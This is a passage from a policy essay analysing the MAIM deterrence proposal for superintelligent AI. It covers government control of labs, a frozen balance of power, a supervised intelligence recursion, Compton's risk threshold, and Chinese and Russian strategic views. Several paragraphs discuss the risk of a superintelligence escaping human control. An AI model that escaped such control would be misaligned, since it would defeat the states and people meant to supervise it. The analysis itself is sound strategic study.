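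That answer makes the government the deterred party, which is coherent, since only a government can restrain all its companies at once. But the government would then have to know what the companies were doing. Hendrycks imagined officials in the White House Situation Room learning of a large Chinese project without knowing how far American companies had got. He thought China probably knew more about those companies than Washington did. He suggested that the government require companies to report to it, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden had used the act for this purpose in a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

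The US government would need the power to stop a company's AI project, but Hendrycks and colleagues propose only light-touch control of AI at home. A president who decided to back down might therefore be unable to stop it quickly, and Beijing could mistake the company's continued work for the president's defiance. The United States would be less likely to make the same mistake about China, because leading Chinese firms must assist their government whenever it asks, according to Arnold. But Washington would have more trouble confirming that a Chinese firm had stopped.

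Delaney expects the American government to take a more active part if China begins sabotage. The *Caroline* affair gives this some support. The steamer belonged to private Americans whom Washington had failed to restrain. After the British destroyed it, Congress passed a law in 1838 that let officials seize ships and weapons bound for private military expeditions abroad. The attack thus helped the government gain the power to prevent another, but under MAIM that power would be most useful before the first attack. If Washington took over the laboratories to restrain them, Beijing might also see this as the start of the state monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues consider so provocative.

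Hendrycks's remark about money suggests that the threat could deter companies directly. If raising funds is their main concern, investors could deter them by refusing to fund a datacentre that a foreign government had threatened to disable. Lenders would have reason to worry, because commercial property insurance usually excludes acts of war. This would require a public and believable threat, which quiet sabotage does not provide.

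### A frozen balance of power

A government that could restrain its companies might not want to. Wildeford and Delaney warned that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and thought the United States might be unwilling to give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. It would lose that chance even if no state ever attacked another.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a bid for dominance as aggression and do not ask whether anyone might have good reasons for one. An American official could accept that China would feel threatened and still prefer American predominance to a world shared with an authoritarian government. Delaney later answered this in part by arguing that the United States could achieve most of its objectives even if both countries remained major powers.

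Hendrycks had suggested another answer in March. He expected rivalry under MAIM to move into robotics, AI chips and drones, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after they stopped trying to regain or win a nuclear monopoly. The end of the Cold War supports him, because deterrence left room for political change. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while both sides were still vulnerable to each other's missiles, and many countries in Eastern Europe became democracies without the United States ever achieving dominance. But fear of nuclear war had also helped keep Western governments from intervening when Soviet troops entered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and people in those countries waited decades for change.

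He also told Frazier that the United States could no longer count on a substantial lead over China. If the chance of dominance is small, the United States loses little by giving it up. But this answer also weakens the case for MAIM, because a smaller chance of a decisive American lead gives China less to fear and less reason to threaten sabotage. A supporter could reply that even a small chance of domination worries a rival more than it attracts the leading country. That is plausible, since governments often weigh losses more heavily than gains, but Hendrycks does not make this argument.

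The paper's proponents described MAIM differently in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article published the week the paper came out. They told American readers that it was "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions, and that the West had a decisive lead in AI chips. A freeze on those terms would suit Washington, but Beijing would have good reason to reject it. Abecassis doubts that either country would settle for the status quo. He writes that China means to match or overtake the United States in science and technology, and that the United States has its own reasons to use AI to defend Western values. Both might accept a freeze more readily if they knew how long it would last.

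### How MAIM would end

Hendrycks and Khoja do not say whether anyone could build a superintelligence under the more verifiable regime that they expect to replace MAIM after "some years". Delaney asked whether MAIM could last for years or decades while states developed superintelligence slowly and safely, but he did so only after their essay appeared, so the gap is more a flaw in the plan than a failure to answer a critic.

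Hendrycks and colleagues go further in the original paper's conclusion, where they envisage a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several states. Hendrycks similarly told Frazier that states might permit the process "much later on" under "more agreeable conditions", such as clear sharing of the benefits or a multilateral arrangement. These remarks roughly identify the builders but leave open how the supervisors would decide that it was safe to begin.

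The paper's discussion of losing control includes one possible standard. Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million. In the interview, Hendrycks put the chance that AI would end in catastrophe, or extremely badly for everyone, at about 50%, down from about 80% some years earlier. His estimate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 170,000 to reach Compton's limit. The comparison is crude, because the 50% covers every way AI could go badly, and a supervised recursion should be much safer than a race.

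The harder problem is measuring the risk. The Manhattan Project's physicists could estimate the risk of igniting the atmosphere from what they knew about nuclear reactions. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a superintelligence would escape control, so supervisors would have to rely on judgement, and their interests would affect it. The country with the better AI would want to start early, and the other could delay indefinitely by calling the evidence insufficient.

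A joint project would also have to run on machines in some country, whose government might seize them at the last moment. Separate projects that advanced in step would avoid this, but would bring back the fear that one side was secretly ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946, when the American Baruch Plan proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, and the plan failed. The order would matter even more with superintelligence, because sabotage might no longer work once a superintelligence existed. A state that gave up the threat of sabotage would therefore need its share of control beforehand.

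States may not be able to choose when MAIM ends, because cheaper training could make AI projects easy to hide before states agree on a replacement.

### Chinese and Russian views

Any of these bargains would need partners, and Hendrycks and Khoja mostly take those partners' thinking for granted. They cite no Chinese source for their assumption that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. Hendrycks was more careful in March 2025, when he told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China already thought this way. He said the paper was so new that he doubted Beijing had noticed it. Abecassis wrote in April that work on AI deterrence should take more account of how China differs in perception, culture, values and tolerance of risk.

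The TIME article illustrates the assumption. Its writers imagine China on the verge of a recursive superintelligence, conclude that the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks, and expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond the same way if the positions were reversed. Intelligence analysts call this reasoning mirror-imaging, and it has misled them before. In September 1962, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because they thought Moscow would find the risk as unattractive as Washington did.

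There is little evidence of what Chinese strategists think about sabotaging AI projects. The English-language debate over MAIM includes no prominent Chinese contribution, and Delaney's report that influential people in China tend to be more sceptical of superintelligence is second-hand. Chinese analysts may have written about the subject in classified or untranslated work, so their absence from the debate does not show that they disagree.

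Published Chinese policy gives only indirect clues about whether officials expect a rival's AI to end China's independence. Arnold cites industrial plans from 2015 and 2017 as signs of Beijing's ambition, and notes that Chinese laboratories speak of helping the nation to lead in AI by 2030, while American ones name AGI or superintelligence as their goal. A plan for industrial leadership is weak evidence either way. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes both technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains. Beijing was objecting mainly to American export controls, but the wording could support either side of the MAIM debate, because a Chinese threat of sabotage would be a coercive measure against a monopoly.

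Official concern about American AI has since grown. In 2026 China's minister of state security wrote that it posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But Chinese leaders could fear attacks by AI systems without believing that a superintelligence would give the United States lasting dominance. One of Delaney's readers argues that a reasonable member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, would not expect the United States to overthrow the party even with a superintelligence. If most Chinese leaders agreed, they would have little reason to run the risks of a maiming attack, and an American race for superintelligence would go largely undeterred.

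China's military writing does suggest that its leaders would understand the method. *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative text by China's Academy of Military Science, defines deterrence as both stopping an opponent from doing something and making it do something. Schelling called the second compellence. A Chinese official might therefore see sabotage to force inspections as ordinary deterrence, while an American official might see it as a new and more aggressive step. The two governments would need to settle that difference before sharing an escalation ladder.

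Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Putin came close to stating MAIM's central premise in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. He added that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. These remarks are old and informal, and do not amount to a doctrine on sabotaging AI projects.

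Even so, a settlement between two countries would have a weakness. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other and then supervised a recursion together, Russia would face a monopoly held by two rivals. It could still threaten their datacentres with cyber forces and nuclear missiles, so Washington and Beijing would have to offer it some share in the arrangement or accept that threat.
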